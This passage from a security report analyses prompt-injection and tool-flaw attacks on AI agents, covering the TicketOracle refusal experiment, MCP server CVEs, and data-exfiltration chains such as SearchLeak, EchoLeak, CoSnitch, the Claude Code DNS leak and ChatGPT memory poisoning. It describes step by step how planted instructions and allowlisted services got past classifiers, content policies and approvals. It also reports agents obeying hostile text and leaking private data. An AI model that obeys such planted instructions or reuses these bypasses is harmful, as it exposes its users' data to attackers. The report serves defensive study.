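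In part of Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian's test of the concert-ticket assistant, an attacker in the position of a user asked it through the ordinary chat window to fetch private records or delete accounts. In one example, the attacker claimed to be doing authorised maintenance. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 refused all 40 of these requests, while Llama 3.3 carried out all 40. A model that refuses such requests would protect a badly built application from many crude attacks.

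But these refusals were relatively easy to justify. A ticket assistant should not delete accounts for a member of the public, and the attacker's own claim was the only sign that they had authority. In BodySnatcher, the platform identified the attacker as an administrator, and administrators do create accounts and assign roles. Reading the user's own mail, as in the forged-click case, is an even more ordinary request. Siu and colleagues' review of planted tasks suggests that an attacker can often choose a request that looks normal.

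Claude and ChatGPT sometimes refuse an attacker's orders that appear to come from the user, but not reliably. In Koi's demonstration, Claude helped to steal the Google token. LayerX found that Claude consistently blocked certain actions and asked for confirmation of others, but the researchers got around both safeguards. In LayerX's memory test, ChatGPT sometimes blocked the planted instruction and sometimes gave only a mild, easily missed warning. In Anthropic's internal exercise, Claude Code almost always obeyed the hostile prompt that an employee had unknowingly pasted.

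Developers could train models to refuse more, but the models would then also refuse real administrators, whose requests can be word for word the same as an attacker's. A model can ask a question about a suspicious request, but if the attacker controls the conversation, the attacker answers it. The model would need proof from outside the conversation, such as a code sent to the administrator's phone. Training the model to ask for that proof before it takes a drastic step would help, but ordinary software has to send the code and check it.

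## Flaws in the tools an agent calls

An attacker who cannot pose as an agent's user or operator can still write text that the agent will read, or type into a public chat window. The harm often happens when the model passes a hostile search term, file name or web address to a tool that acts on it without checking it. A model that refused to pass on the hostile value would protect even a badly written tool, so the safety of such a tool can depend on how reliably the model refuses.

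### The model as a carrier

Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian describe these attacks as a sequence in which the attacker supplies ordinary language, the model turns it into something structured, such as a database query or page code, and a conventional component acts on the result. The consequences are usually the same as in a conventional application. The model mainly adds a route to components that strangers could not otherwise reach. Developers may have left out input checks on those components for that reason.

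If the model only passes an attack on to a tool, developers can usually defend the tool by familiar means, treating whatever the model writes as untrusted input. Sometimes these defences are too weak. For example, parameterised queries protect only the values in a database query, but some applications let the model write the whole query. For these applications, Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian recommend a read-only database account, a list of permitted tables and a check that rejects destructive operations.

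Such applications also weaken the claim that the model rarely creates the flaw. A developer who has a model write database queries at a website visitor's request has nearly let the visitor write them, which few developers would do directly. Connecting the model to the database is the mistake, even if the database has no bugs. Hardy's compiler similarly became unsafe when somebody gave it a new permission.

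### The TicketOracle experiment

TicketOracle is the concert-ticket assistant that Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian built, whose unchecked tool could reach an administrative interface closed to outsiders. In April 2026 the researchers tried five kinds of attack on seven models:

- **Port probe:** the attacker asks the assistant to find out whether a service is running at a particular connection point on the machine.
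- **Data leak:** the attacker asks for private user records.
- **Record change:** the attacker asks the assistant to delete a user or an event.
- **Blind change:** the attacker requests a similar change through an address that returns nothing, so the researchers checked the server's log to see whether it had happened.
- **Planted review:** the attacker hides an instruction in a concert review, and another user later asks about that concert.

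The table shows how many of ten attempts succeeded against each model in each scenario. Except in the blind scenario, an attempt counted as a success only if the assistant both sent the request and reported the result.

| Model | Port probe | Data leak | Record change | Blind change | Planted review | Planted review, stricter instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 6 | 10 |
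| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 9 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-oss 120B | 3 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 0 | 7 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When the attacker typed directly to the assistant, 143 of 280 attempts succeeded. Among the four models with mixed results, refusals did not match the seriousness of the request. GPT-oss never gave away the user records but changed records all ten times. Gemini would not probe a port, a fairly mild request, but it also changed records all ten times. Neither model made the blind change, although it would have had the same effect on the system. An operator who tested one of these requests would have learned little about the others.

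The stricter instructions gave the model an allowlist of addresses and told it to refuse all others, but no code enforced the list. The instructions stopped every direct attack, even those on Llama. Against the planted review, they cut GPT-oss's failures from five to none, while Llama's rose from six to ten.

Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian conclude that the stricter wording amplified the attack on Llama, but they had also changed the attack. The new review falsely announced that the list of permitted addresses had grown, which may have caused the increase. Either way, a stranger's review overrode the developer's rule. Ordinary code that checked the address against a fixed list would have prevented this.

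The experiment is small, and a model that complied with a quarter of all requests would still refuse ten in a row about 6% of the time. The ten attempts were also not independent, because they took place in a single conversation. For example, Claude's refusals of the port probe grew shorter and firmer as the researchers repeated the request. The researchers did not optimise their attacks, and the developers of all seven models have since released newer models.

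The results still give some support to model-side defence, since simple commands to ignore earlier instructions no longer reliably worked. But an operator who replaced GPT-5.2 or Claude with a cheaper model could lose that protection even if the application's code stayed the same. Two ordinary measures would have protected every model. The application could have built each address itself from a concert's identifier, and the administrative interface could have required a login.

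### Two flaws in Semantic Kernel

TicketOracle's tool was deliberately unsafe, but Microsoft (2026) found two tools that were unsafe by accident in Semantic Kernel, its open-source framework for building agents. A flaw in a framework can affect every product built on it.

The first flaw, CVE-2026-26030, was in a search component. With the default settings, Semantic Kernel inserted a value chosen by the model into a line of program code and ran it. The researchers demonstrated the flaw on an agent that found hotels, where the value was supposed to be the name of a city. The framework's developers had foreseen the danger and added a check that rejected code containing any name on a list of dangerous ones. The researchers got past the check with names missing from the list, and a single prompt then started a program on the computer that ran the agent. The repaired version permits only a short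 list of harmless operations.

The second flaw, CVE-2026-25592, let an attacker escape a sandbox. Semantic Kernel can run code in an isolated cloud environment, and a helper function copies files from there to the computer that hosts the agent. Somebody had accidentally marked this function as a tool, so the model could call it and choose where the file went. An attacker could have made the agent create a harmful program in the sandbox and copy it to a place where the host would run it at the next sign-in. The fix removed the model's access to the function and added a check on the destination. For developers who could not update at once, MITRE's *CVE-2026-25592* (2026) suggests a filter that checks each file location against a list of permitted ones.

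The second flaw fits the carrier account less well. The helper function was reasonably safe while only a developer's own code could call it. The framework mistakenly included it in the list of tools the model could call, and a program without a model would have had no such list. The sandbox itself did not fail, but the model could now bypass it. This makes containment difficult in practice, because a boundary holds only if somebody has checked every function that crosses it.

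The two flaws became public in February 2026, three months before the full account, according to GitLab's *CVE-2026-25592* (2026) and *CVE-2026-26030* (2026). Microsoft's *CVE-2026-26030* rates the search flaw's severity 9.9 out of 10 but calls exploitation unlikely and lists no known attacks. An attacker would have needed to influence the input of an agent that used the search component in its default form. GitLab's advisory recommends against using that component in production at all.

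Microsoft concludes that models "aren't security boundaries" and that developers should treat any value a model can influence as if an attacker had written it. The demonstrations only partly support this, because they show that a model can pass on a hostile value but not how often a leading model would. The researchers demonstrated the search flaw with a model running on their own machine, and they reported no refusal rates.

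### A cloud tool and a chat page

The command injection flaw in the Amazon cloud tool, CVE-2025-5277, was in aws-mcp-server, which Amazon did not make. GCVE (2025) lists the vendor as "alexei-led" and credits a researcher at the security company Snyk with the discovery. Snyk's *Prompt Injection Meets MCP* (2025) found that attackers could use prompt injection to exploit a coding mistake in an MCP server.

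Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian describe how such an attack would go:

1. The attacker plants an instruction in a file in a code repository.
2. A developer refers to that file while working with a coding assistant that is connected to the server.
3. The developer asks for something harmless, such as a list of the company's cloud storage.
4. The model adds the attacker's command to its tool call, and the server runs both.

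The server would typically run on the developer's own machine, where the attacker could not contact it. Version 1.3.0 fixed the flaw. Snyk scored the flaw 9.4, and NVD's *CVE-2025-5277 Detail* contains no separate assessment.

The repair removes only part of the danger. The tool exists to run Amazon cloud commands, so a repaired server would reject any other command but might still run a legitimate cloud command that the planted text suggested. The cloud account's permissions or the model would have to prevent that.

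In 2024, Johann Rehberger found that DeepSeek's chat page rendered the model's answers as HTML, which is an XSS flaw. According to Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian, the attacker's text contained an encoded script, which the model decoded and returned as its answer. The browser then ran the script with access to the user's login token. A filter that looked for scripts in the incoming text could have missed this one, because it appeared in decoded form only in the output. The standard fix is to make the browser display the answer as plain text. The same mistake can be worse in an application that saves the model's answers in reports or support tickets, since the script can then run for everyone who opens them.

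### Requests that give the model nothing to refuse

Attackers can exploit some tool flaws without making the model do anything suspicious. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian cite a public report about a customer-service chatbot that looked up orders. The chatbot gave the contact details on an order to anyone who asked, without checking whose order it was. The order numbers followed a predictable pattern and nothing limited the number of requests, so an outsider could collect other customers' email and delivery addresses. A real customer might ask the same question, so no amount of training would have let the model tell customers from outsiders, and only the ordering system could have checked whose order it was.

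In June 2026, Microsoft (2026) described AutoJack, an attack chain that only required the agent to open a web page. It combined three ordinary flaws in AutoGen Studio, a program for experimenting with agents. AutoGen Studio accepted certain connections from the machine it ran on, because a stranger's website could not normally make them. It also skipped the login check for those connections and started whatever program they named.

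The first assumption failed when a browsing agent ran on the same machine. When the agent opened the attacker's page, the page's script ran locally and could connect to AutoGen Studio, which then started the attacker's program under the developer's account. In the demonstration, a user asked the agent to summarise the page, and it did. Microsoft says its filter for planted instructions might catch text that lures an agent to such a page, but does not intercept the script that runs afterwards. The fix restored the login check and stopped AutoGen Studio from accepting the program's name from the connection. Microsoft found no trace of the affected component in the current published package, and says only developers who had built AutoGen Studio from its source code were exposed.

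The table applies the test from the cases of forged orders, a model that ignores instructions in outside content but still obeys its user.

| Case | Would that model have stopped it? | Which control would have stopped it? |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic Kernel search | Yes, unless the attacker was the agent's user | Permitting only harmless operations in a search |
| Semantic Kernel file copying | Yes, unless the attacker was the agent's user | Keeping the function off the model's list of tools |
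| aws-mcp-server | Yes | Rejecting anything except a single cloud command |
| DeepSeek chat page | Yes, unless the user had entered the text | Displaying answers as plain text |
| Order chatbot | No | Checking that the order belongs to the person asking |
| AutoGen Studio | No | Requiring a login for the connection |

Every case was included because a tool was faulty, so the last column was bound to favour repair, and the middle column is more informative. A model that ignored planted text would have helped in four of the six cases, compared with almost none of the cases in which the attacker forged an order. Defences in the model are therefore useful even when a tool is faulty, provided that the attacker's text reaches the model as content and the attack depends on an action the model could refuse.

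### How common the flaws are

Estimates of the share of MCP servers with flaws range from 86% to well under 1%, because researchers have counted different things. In *MCP-in-SoS*, Kumar, Srikanteswara and colleagues (2026) ran automated code analysis on 222 public repositories of Python servers and found at least one weakness in 191 of them (86%). This kind of analysis checks code for risky patterns without running it, so a pattern it reports may be harmless.

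*VIPER-MCP* (Sun, Kang and colleagues, 2026) used a much stricter test. It scanned 39,884 repositories and counted a flaw only if a test agent, given a request in ordinary language, called the faulty tool and produced a visible effect. It found 106 previously unknown flaws, or about one for every 376 repositories. So far, 67 of them have CVE numbers.

The 86% figure probably overstates the share of servers that an attacker could exploit. One scanner that Kumar and colleagues used on some of their repositories was made by Cisco. When Sun and colleagues tested a version of it, it flagged 32 of 130 servers in which two experts had found no exploitable flaw of the kinds under study.

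The VIPER-MCP figure is probably too low. The scan covered only command injection, SSRF and path traversal, a flaw in which a file name leads a program outside its intended folder. Sun and colleagues also report that their method missed 10 of 130 servers with known flaws, or 7.7%, but they had discovered 67 of those servers with the same method. If it found all 67 again, it missed 10 of the other 63, or about 16%.

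Two further studies examined flaws that were already public. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (He, Patel and Wang, 2026) confirmed 24 CVE entries up to February 2026, in MCP servers and the software that connects to them. Eighteen involved poor input checking, and 21 were rated high or critical. Three of the critical entries were in a server that Anthropic publishes, so the problem extends beyond hobby projects. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (Shi, Fu and colleagues, 2026) collected 53 flaws in 45 servers. Command injection accounted for 27 of the flaws, and in 43 of the 53, untrusted input reached a sensitive operation without adequate checks.

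These two counts overlap, since both draw on public CVE records, and they depend heavily on judgement about what to include. The two teams started with 119 and 116 records that mentioned MCP, but He and colleagues kept 24, while Shi and colleagues kept 35 and added 18 from project discussions. Neither study can show what share of servers is unsafe, because neither looked for safe ones. Both found that most of the known flaws are long-familiar mistakes in handling input.

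He and colleagues add that an attacker can exploit many of the server flaws without going through a language model, so a model's refusal doesn't protect a faulty server that accepts connections from outsiders.

### What agents do with hostile values

Sun and colleagues found that agents often changed a hostile value before passing it to the tool. An agent might replace the attacker's value with a normal number, or neutralise characters that looked like a typing mistake. These changes unintentionally protected some faulty tools.

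When an agent doesn't send a tool the input an attack needs, an attacker who can see the results can revise the request and try again. VIPER-MCP did this by comparing what the agent actually sent with what the attack needed. One command injection flaw took eight rounds and one path traversal flaw took five, so a test that sends each attack only once could make a faulty server look safe. On the 130 servers with known flaws, the full method succeeded against 120. When it built on a randomly chosen earlier attempt instead of the most promising one, it succeeded against 77.

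The attacks in VIPER-MCP mostly resemble requests from a user. A model may be less likely to follow the same words on a web page, so the results don't show how many of the 106 flaws an attacker could reach through planted text. For a server that runs on its owner's laptop, planted text may be an attacker's only route, as it was for aws-mcp-server.

Refusals had a clearer effect on the attacking side. Sun and colleagues also compared five models as attackers. Claude Haiku 4.5 achieved almost nothing because it refused to write the attacks, while GPT-5.4-mini succeeded against as many as 88 of the 130 servers. Attackers choose which model to use, so if one refuses, they can switch to another.

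### Repairing the code or warning the model

Repairing an MCP server can take a lot of work. Shi and colleagues found that the average repair changed about 204 lines of code in three or four files, although a few large rewrites could account for much of that average. Maintainers took an average of 37 days to repair a flaw, and unrepaired flaws had been public for an average of 92 days. Of 41 repairs, four left the flaw exploitable. The maintainer of one server that converted web pages to text responded to an SSRF flaw by adding a check for private addresses, but a user soon pointed out that attackers could bypass it.

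Shi and colleagues therefore propose SpellSmith, which tries to steer the model without changing the server's code. Every MCP tool has a short description that the model reads when deciding what to call. In a sample of 1,856 tools, only 7% of these descriptions contained any security guidance. SpellSmith uses the description and the list of inputs to estimate what might go wrong, then adds a warning that names the risky inputs and the kinds of request to reject. It also adds a step called reflection, in which the model reconsiders before each call whether the call fits the user's request and whether the values look dangerous.

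They tested SpellSmith on OpenAI's GPT-4o with 792 attack prompts based on the flaws they had collected. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded.

| Warning in the tool description | Without reflection | With reflection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.61% | 2.19% |
| General warning about this kind of flaw | 21.63% | 0.67% |
| Warning about the wrong flaw | 9.89% | 0.17% |
| Warning about the flaw SpellSmith identified | 6.69% | 0.04% |

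With the full method, an attack succeeded at least once in only one of the 792 cases, a large effect for a change that doesn't alter the server code. But the third row suggests that the warnings work partly by making the model more suspicious in general. A warning about the wrong flaw did better than an accurate but general one, and nearly as well as the warning about the right flaw.

General suspicion can lead an agent to refuse harmless requests to open files or run commands, which file and cloud tools have to do. Shi and colleagues report no test of how often the guarded agent refused such requests, and an agent that refused everything would have scored zero in every cell. They used one model, which is now old, and a fixed set of attacks. Nasr and colleagues showed that this kind of test is poor evidence of robustness.

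SpellSmith's attacks also arrive as user input. In TicketOracle, stricter instructions stopped every attack made through user input too, but with Llama, a planted review got past them every time. Nobody has shown that a better tool description would stop attacks that got past those instructions.

Shi and colleagues consider their method about as effective as repairing the code and say it needs fewer resources, but the two sets of figures measure different things. Four of the 41 code repairs failed, so most removed the flaw for every attacker. SpellSmith's 0.04% is the success rate per attack attempt, and the flaw remains in the code. The method is most useful to someone who depends on a faulty server and cannot change its code, since that person could add a warning the same day instead of waiting weeks for the maintainer. If a maintainer added only the warning, anyone able to contact the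 server directly could still attack it.

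## Flaws that let stolen data out

An attacker who gets an agent to read a private email still needs a way to receive its contents. Willison calls the combination of private data, text from strangers and a way to send data out the "lethal trifecta". Removing any one of the three prevents this kind of theft, and he thinks the way out is generally the easiest to remove. The agent could then still obey planted instructions, but the attacker would learn nothing from it. This defense is enough only if somebody finds every way out and the agent can't do serious harm without one.

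Stolen data most often leaves in a web address. An address can carry extra text, and the server that receives the request can record all of it. If an agent's answer contains an image whose address includes a stolen password, the user's browser sends the password to the server when it automatically loads the image. A link does the same when someone clicks it. By June 2025, Willison (2025) had counted a dozen products with this kind of leak.

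### SearchLeak

The Microsoft 365 Copilot assistant can search an employee's email, calendar and company files. *SearchLeak* (2026), by the data security company Varonis, describes three flaws in the assistant's search page that let an attacker steal from all of these sources if the employee clicked one link. The link led to a genuine Microsoft site, so filters that check a site's reputation were unlikely to block it.

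1. The link contained a search query, as links to search pages often do. Copilot treated the query as an instruction and carried it out when the page opened. An attacker could tell it to find an email and put the subject line in the address of an image.
2. Microsoft's software neutralised any page code in Copilot's answers by turning it into plain text, but only after the answer was complete. The browser displayed the answer as it arrived, so it had already requested the image by then.
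3. The page's content security policy blocked images from unknown sites but allowed them from Bing, Microsoft's search engine. Bing offers a search by image, for which its own server fetches a picture from any address it receives. The browser's permitted request to Bing therefore led Bing to contact the attacker's server, with the subject line in the address.

The attack depended on all three flaws. Without the first, the attacker could not have placed an image in the answer. Without the second, the image would have stayed harmless text, and without the third, the browser would have blocked the image.

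The second flaw is a race condition and the third is server-side request forgery, both much older than language models. Bing was also a confused deputy, because its server could contact sites that the page could not. A content security policy restricts only the browser. Varonis regards the first flaw as specific to AI. A conventional search page would have run the query and shown the results to the user, giving an attacker nothing. But the flaw also resembles CSRF, since a stranger's link started an action in the user's logged-in session.

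Varonis's published example steals one email subject line. Even that can be useful to an attacker, because subject lines sometimes contain login codes that are still valid. Varonis infers from Copilot's permissions that an attacker could also have taken meeting notes, salary information and other files.

Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), published on 4 June, lists the chain as CVE-2026-42824 and classes it as command injection, a label that does not cover the race condition or the role of Bing. According to The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox*, Microsoft rated the flaw critical, but its CVSS base score was only 6.5 because the victim had to click. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers and found no evidence of malicious use. Varonis advises developers to sanitize an assistant's output before the browser displays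 any of it, and to check their allowlists for services that fetch user-supplied addresses.

### EchoLeak

A year earlier, data could leave Copilot in much the same way. Researchers at Aim Security reported the EchoLeak chain to Microsoft in January 2025. The attacker only had to send an employee an email containing instructions for Copilot, and the employee did not have to click anything. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, Copilot might retrieve the email together with internal documents and follow the instructions.

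*Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) explains how researchers got past Microsoft's safeguards. A classifier was supposed to block emails containing instructions for an AI, but their email addressed its human recipient and never mentioned an assistant. Copilot also removed outside links and images from its answers, but only if they were written in one particular notation.

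The content security policy then blocked the image, so the researchers searched the permitted domains for a service that would fetch an outside address. They found one in SharePoint, Microsoft's file-sharing product, but it worked only if the employee accepted an invitation from the attacker. A second service, in Microsoft Teams, worked without an invitation. The email also told Copilot not to cite it, so the employee had no sign of where the odd answer came from.

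Microsoft fixed EchoLeak on its servers in May 2025 and published it as CVE-2025-32711 in June. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that Microsoft rated its severity 9.3 and the NVD rated it 7.5, and that Microsoft reported no known exploitation.

### What changed between the two

*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), an academic case study based on public information, describes two of the changes Microsoft reportedly made. Copilot began to strip embedded images and the overlooked kind of link from incoming outside content, and Microsoft added options to stop Copilot from using outside emails in some contexts. Both changes dealt with hostile text in what Copilot retrieved, so neither would have stopped SearchLeak, whose instructions arrived in the link.

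In July 2025, Microsoft (2025) set out a policy close to the argument for blocking the ways data can get out. The company expected some prompt injections to succeed and aimed to design its products so that these attacks would do no damage. It would use fixed rules to block known ways of sending data out. After each report, it would fix the flaw and look for variants.

SearchLeak is hard to reconcile with that last promise. The list of permitted image sources that Ravia had published already included Bing. Microsoft knew that Aim Security's researchers had used one service on the list to fetch an outside address, yet a year later another service on the list could still do so. Microsoft may have had good reasons to keep Bing on the list, such as letting an assistant display its pictures, but it could have blocked only the image-search function.

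EchoLeak, SearchLeak and Reprompt (a similar chain that Microsoft fixed in January 2026) show that Microsoft repeatedly missed related flaws. The Next Web goes further, describing them as three disclosures in six months, each of which bypassed the protections from the previous fix. But the cases don't show that every fix failed, because EchoLeak became public a year before SearchLeak, and Reprompt affected Copilot Personal, the consumer version.

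### CoSnitch

Varonis' *CoSnitch*, published in August 2026, describes another chain in Copilot Personal. A link could again carry a prompt, and an undocumented setting in the link made Copilot run the prompt as soon as the page loaded. The researchers discovered the setting by repeatedly asking Copilot why a prompt could not run automatically. One of its answers named the setting and said Microsoft had disabled it, but the setting still worked.

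The prompt could make Copilot search any Gmail, Google Drive or calendar account the user had connected. In one test, Copilot retrieved an email that contained a password. Copilot can also open web pages to summarise them, so the prompt included an instruction to open a page on the attacker's server, with the stolen text in the page's address.

CoSnitch gets in by following the same pattern as Reprompt and SearchLeak, but it sends the stolen data out differently. SearchLeak needed two ordinary software flaws to get an image request past the browser's defences. CoSnitch used Copilot's own page-fetching feature to send the data, so there was no image to sanitise and no browser policy to bypass. Fixing both of the flaws SearchLeak relied on to send data out would not have affected CoSnitch.

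Varonis reported CoSnitch in December 2025, six months before SearchLeak became public and while Reprompt was still unfixed, so CoSnitch is not evidence that the SearchLeak fix failed. Microsoft did not release patches until 18 August 2026. Varonis has seen no evidence that anyone exploited the chain.

The same combination has appeared in Rovo, an assistant made by the software company Atlassian. Varonis' *RovoBlast* (2026) describes a link that put an attacker's instructions into Rovo. The data left through Rovo's own browsing agent, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover RovoBlast Vulnerability in Atlassian AI Assistant*. Atlassian has since fixed the flaw.

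When an assistant sends stolen data directly, the customer may be unable to see it happen. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes another chain, ShadowLeak, in which a hidden instruction in an email made ChatGPT's Deep Research feature send inbox data to an attacker. The request came from the service's own servers, so it might not have appeared in the user's browser or an employer's monitoring logs, and only the vendor can reliably block requests sent this way.

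### A permitted command in Claude Code

Anthropic's Claude Code can run commands on a programmer's computer. In 2025 it asked for approval before running most commands, but not for those on a list that Anthropic considered safe. *Claude Code*, a post on Johann Rehberger's blog Embrace The Red, reports that the list included several tools for testing network connections.

Those tools can leak data even though they send no files. Before a computer can contact a site, it has to look up the site's name, and whoever owns a domain can see the names that others look up within it. Rehberger hid an instruction in a source code file. When Claude Code analysed the file, it read a secret key from the project, put the key into a name, and looked up that name. The lookup sent the key to Rehberger's server, and Claude Code did not ask for approval first.

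Claude refused when the planted text asked directly for the key, so Rehberger had to disguise the request. It also refused to contact sites known for security testing but accepted an ordinary domain. Claude's training therefore made the attack somewhat harder, but a sound rule about network access would have been more difficult to defeat.

Rehberger reported the flaw on 26 May 2025, and Anthropic fixed it by 6 June. The official description, in *CVE-2025-55284* (2025) from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, attributes the flaw to "an overly broad allowlist of safe commands". Rehberger had suggested taking the network tools off the list so that Claude Code would ask before using them. That stops these tools from sending data out without the user's approval, but it relies on the user to refuse. Few of the testers in Anthropic's later experiment refused dangerous commands.

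Claude Code's page-fetching tool could also leak data at the time. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026) describes how the tool could open anything on the Hugging Face site without permission, including files that an attacker had put there. Hugging Face counts downloads, so an attacker could use the counts to receive information from the agent. This flaw affected versions from 0.2.54 onward, so it already existed when Anthropic fixed the network commands in 1.0.4, and it remained until 2026.

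### ChatGPT's memory in 2024

In April 2023, Rehberger reported to OpenAI that planted instructions could make ChatGPT send out data through image addresses. That December, OpenAI introduced a check on whether an address was safe to display, but each app had to make the check itself, and only the web version did. The iPhone app remained vulnerable, and OpenAI later released Android and Mac apps with the same flaw.

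OpenAI later gave ChatGPT a memory that carried over between conversations. Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)* describes how a web page could plant an instruction in that memory, so that a leak continued in every later conversation instead of ending with the first. In the Mac app, the instruction made ChatGPT add an invisible image to its answers, and the image's address sent the attacker what the user and ChatGPT had written.

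OpenAI fixed the Mac app in September 2024, about 17 months after the first report. The fix stopped the data from leaving, but a web page could still plant a false memory. OpenAI had closed Rehberger's earlier report about planted memories because it considered them a model safety issue rather than a security issue.

### Why allowlists leak

Bing was a reputable site on SearchLeak's allowlist, but it would pass data to a site that was not on the list. Other products have had similar problems. The table shows four that Willison describes, along with Claude Code's page-fetching tool.

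| Product | What its allowlist admitted | How an attacker could receive data |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman AI, an email assistant | Google's document site | Through a Google form, which stores what a request sends to it |
| Claude Cowork, an Anthropic agent | Anthropic's own service for developers | By having the agent upload files to the attacker's Anthropic account |
| Agentforce, Salesforce's agent platform | A domain whose registration had expired | By registering the domain |
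| Antigravity, Google's programming tool | A public service that records web requests | By reading the recorded requests |
| Claude Code | All of Hugging Face | Through the download counts of the attacker's own files |

The Salesforce case was a maintenance mistake that a regular review of the allowlist would have caught. The other cases are harder to prevent because nothing was wrong with the sites. A domain name shows which company runs a service, but the service may let anyone open an account and read the data sent to it. An allowlist limited to services without public accounts, forwarding or image fetching would be much safer, but it would exclude many sites that people want an agent to use.

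Data can also leak through software outside the agent. PromptArmor, a security company, points out that chat apps such as Telegram and Slack fetch a preview of any link that appears in a message. When a user talks to an agent through one of these apps, a link in the agent's answer can send data out without the user clicking it. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork agent could email its own user without asking for approval, and those emails could contain outside images. The images loaded when the user opened the email, which could send data out even though the email itself stayed in the user's inbox.

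### Approving the address rather than the site

OpenAI decided that lists of trusted sites were inadequate because a trusted site may redirect a request to an untrusted one, and because a strict list produces so many warnings that people learn to click through them (*Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link*, 2026).

An alternative is to check the full address. A separate program searches the public web and records the addresses it finds, without access to any user's conversations. An agent may automatically load any address already in this record. An address just made up to hold a user's password won't be in the record, so the software tells the agent to try another site or warns the user before opening the address. OpenAI uses this check in several products, including for searches and page visits in Deep Research.

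This rule is stronger than SearchLeak's allowlist, which accepted any Bing address, and it does not depend on the model recognising an attack. But it cannot stop every leak, because an agent can convey information by choosing which public addresses to visit. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* suggests preventing an agent from loading the same address repeatedly in a session, which would make such signalling harder. Rehberger also worries that some of OpenAI's developers may not know about the mechanism and may leave it out of a new product, as the Mac and Android apps lacked the earlier check.

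Anthropic let Claude's page-fetching tool open only addresses that the user had typed, that a web search had returned or that appeared on a page it had already opened, so Claude could not make up an address. Ayush Paul still got data out by building a site whose pages had links for the letters of the alphabet and persuading Claude to spell out answers by following them. The links Claude followed revealed the user's name, home city and employer to the site. In response, Anthropic stopped letting Claude follow links from fetched pages.

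Restricting an exit is worthwhile even if some data can still get through. A choice among 26 equally likely links conveys about 4.7 bits (log₂ 26). A short name takes only a handful of choices, but a 3,000-character letter would take about 3,000, which somebody might notice. The remaining danger is mostly to short secrets, such as passwords and login codes. In an extreme case Microsoft describes, an attacker who can see whether an agent has used a tool learns a single bit.

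### The two questions

The table applies the same test as before, which assumes a model that ignores instructions in outside content but still obeys its user. It also shows what an attacker could have done if the developer had fixed only the flaw that let data out.

| Chain | Would that model have stopped it? | Which control would have stopped it? | What would remain with only the exit closed? |
|---|---|---|---|
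| SearchLeak | No | Waiting for the user to submit the query, or cleaning the answer before display | Starting a search that the user did not request |
| EchoLeak | Yes | Excluding services that fetch outside addresses from the image allowlist | Distorting Copilot's answers |
| CoSnitch, theft by link | No | Waiting for the user to submit the prompt | Running other prompts as the user |
| CoSnitch, memory planted by a web page | Yes | Asking the user before saving a memory | All of it, since no data has to leave |
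| Claude Code | Yes | Limiting the agent's network access | Misdirecting the agent's work |
| ChatGPT memory | Yes | Checking image addresses in every app | Planting false memories |

A model that ignored planted text would have stopped four of the six leaks. It would not have stopped the two in which a link supplied the prompt, because the model received the instruction as if it came from the user. These two cases are as much forged orders as leaks, and the simplest fix is to let a link fill in a prompt but not submit it.

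For every chain, at least one control would have stopped the attack without any change to the model. Reddy and Gujral reach a similar conclusion about EchoLeak. They expect that a strict content security policy would stop the automatic leak, but that labelling outside text as untrusted would not be enough by itself. They ran no experiments, so these are judgements.

Deciding which services to put on a list of permitted ones involves guesswork, because it is easier to see that a service should have been left off after someone has used it to steal data. Information-flow control would avoid some of this guesswork by checking where private data may go, whoever asked for it, but only if its designers had recognised that an image request or a name lookup can send data.

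### Harm without an exit

Fixing the flaws that let stolen data out does not protect a user from an agent that does damage with the access it already has. Microsoft's list of possible consequences includes an agent that emails fraudulent links to its user's colleagues. Such a message would pass the usual checks for forged senders because it would come from the user's own account. GPT-Red's attack on the vending machine also stole no data.

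Attackers can also profit from what an agent tells its user. Microsoft found 31 companies in 14 industries trying to plant recommendations in assistants' memory. The companies wanted their names to appear in later answers to users, so they didn't need the assistants to send anything back to them.

In one CoSnitch demonstration, Varonis planted a memory that made Copilot describe a software vulnerability as posing no risk. An employee who relied on that answer might leave the software unpatched. Changing the employee's password would not remove the memory, and a monitor for stolen data would have nothing to detect.

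## Permissions wider than the task

The wider an agent's existing access, the more harm it can do with it. In the three cases below, the main ordinary flaw was access wider than the job required, and the software around the agent mostly worked as designed. Two were demonstrations, but in the third, someone published an unauthorised release of a popular programming tool.

### One token for public and private code

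GitHub hosts software projects in repositories, which owners can make public or private. Anyone with an account can file an issue, such as a bug report, on a public repository. GitHub's official MCP server lets an agent read issues and propose code changes with the access its user has granted.

Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes an attack on a user whose agent could reach public and private repositories through one connection. The attacker filed an issue on a public repository that contained instructions, and the user later asked the agent to look at the open issues there. The agent, which ran on Claude 4 Opus, read the issue and collected information from the private repositories. It put that information in a pull request (a proposed code change) on the public repository, where anyone could read it. The leaked details included the names of private projects, the user's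 salary and a plan to move to South America.

Invariant Labs, a security company, set up the repositories for the demonstration and reported no real victim. It said GitHub could not solve the problem by patching the server, because the server's code had no bug. It recommended giving an agent access only to the repositories it needs and limiting it to one repository per session. Ordinary code can enforce the one-repository limit by comparing the repositories named in successive tool calls, and Invariant Labs sells software that does this.

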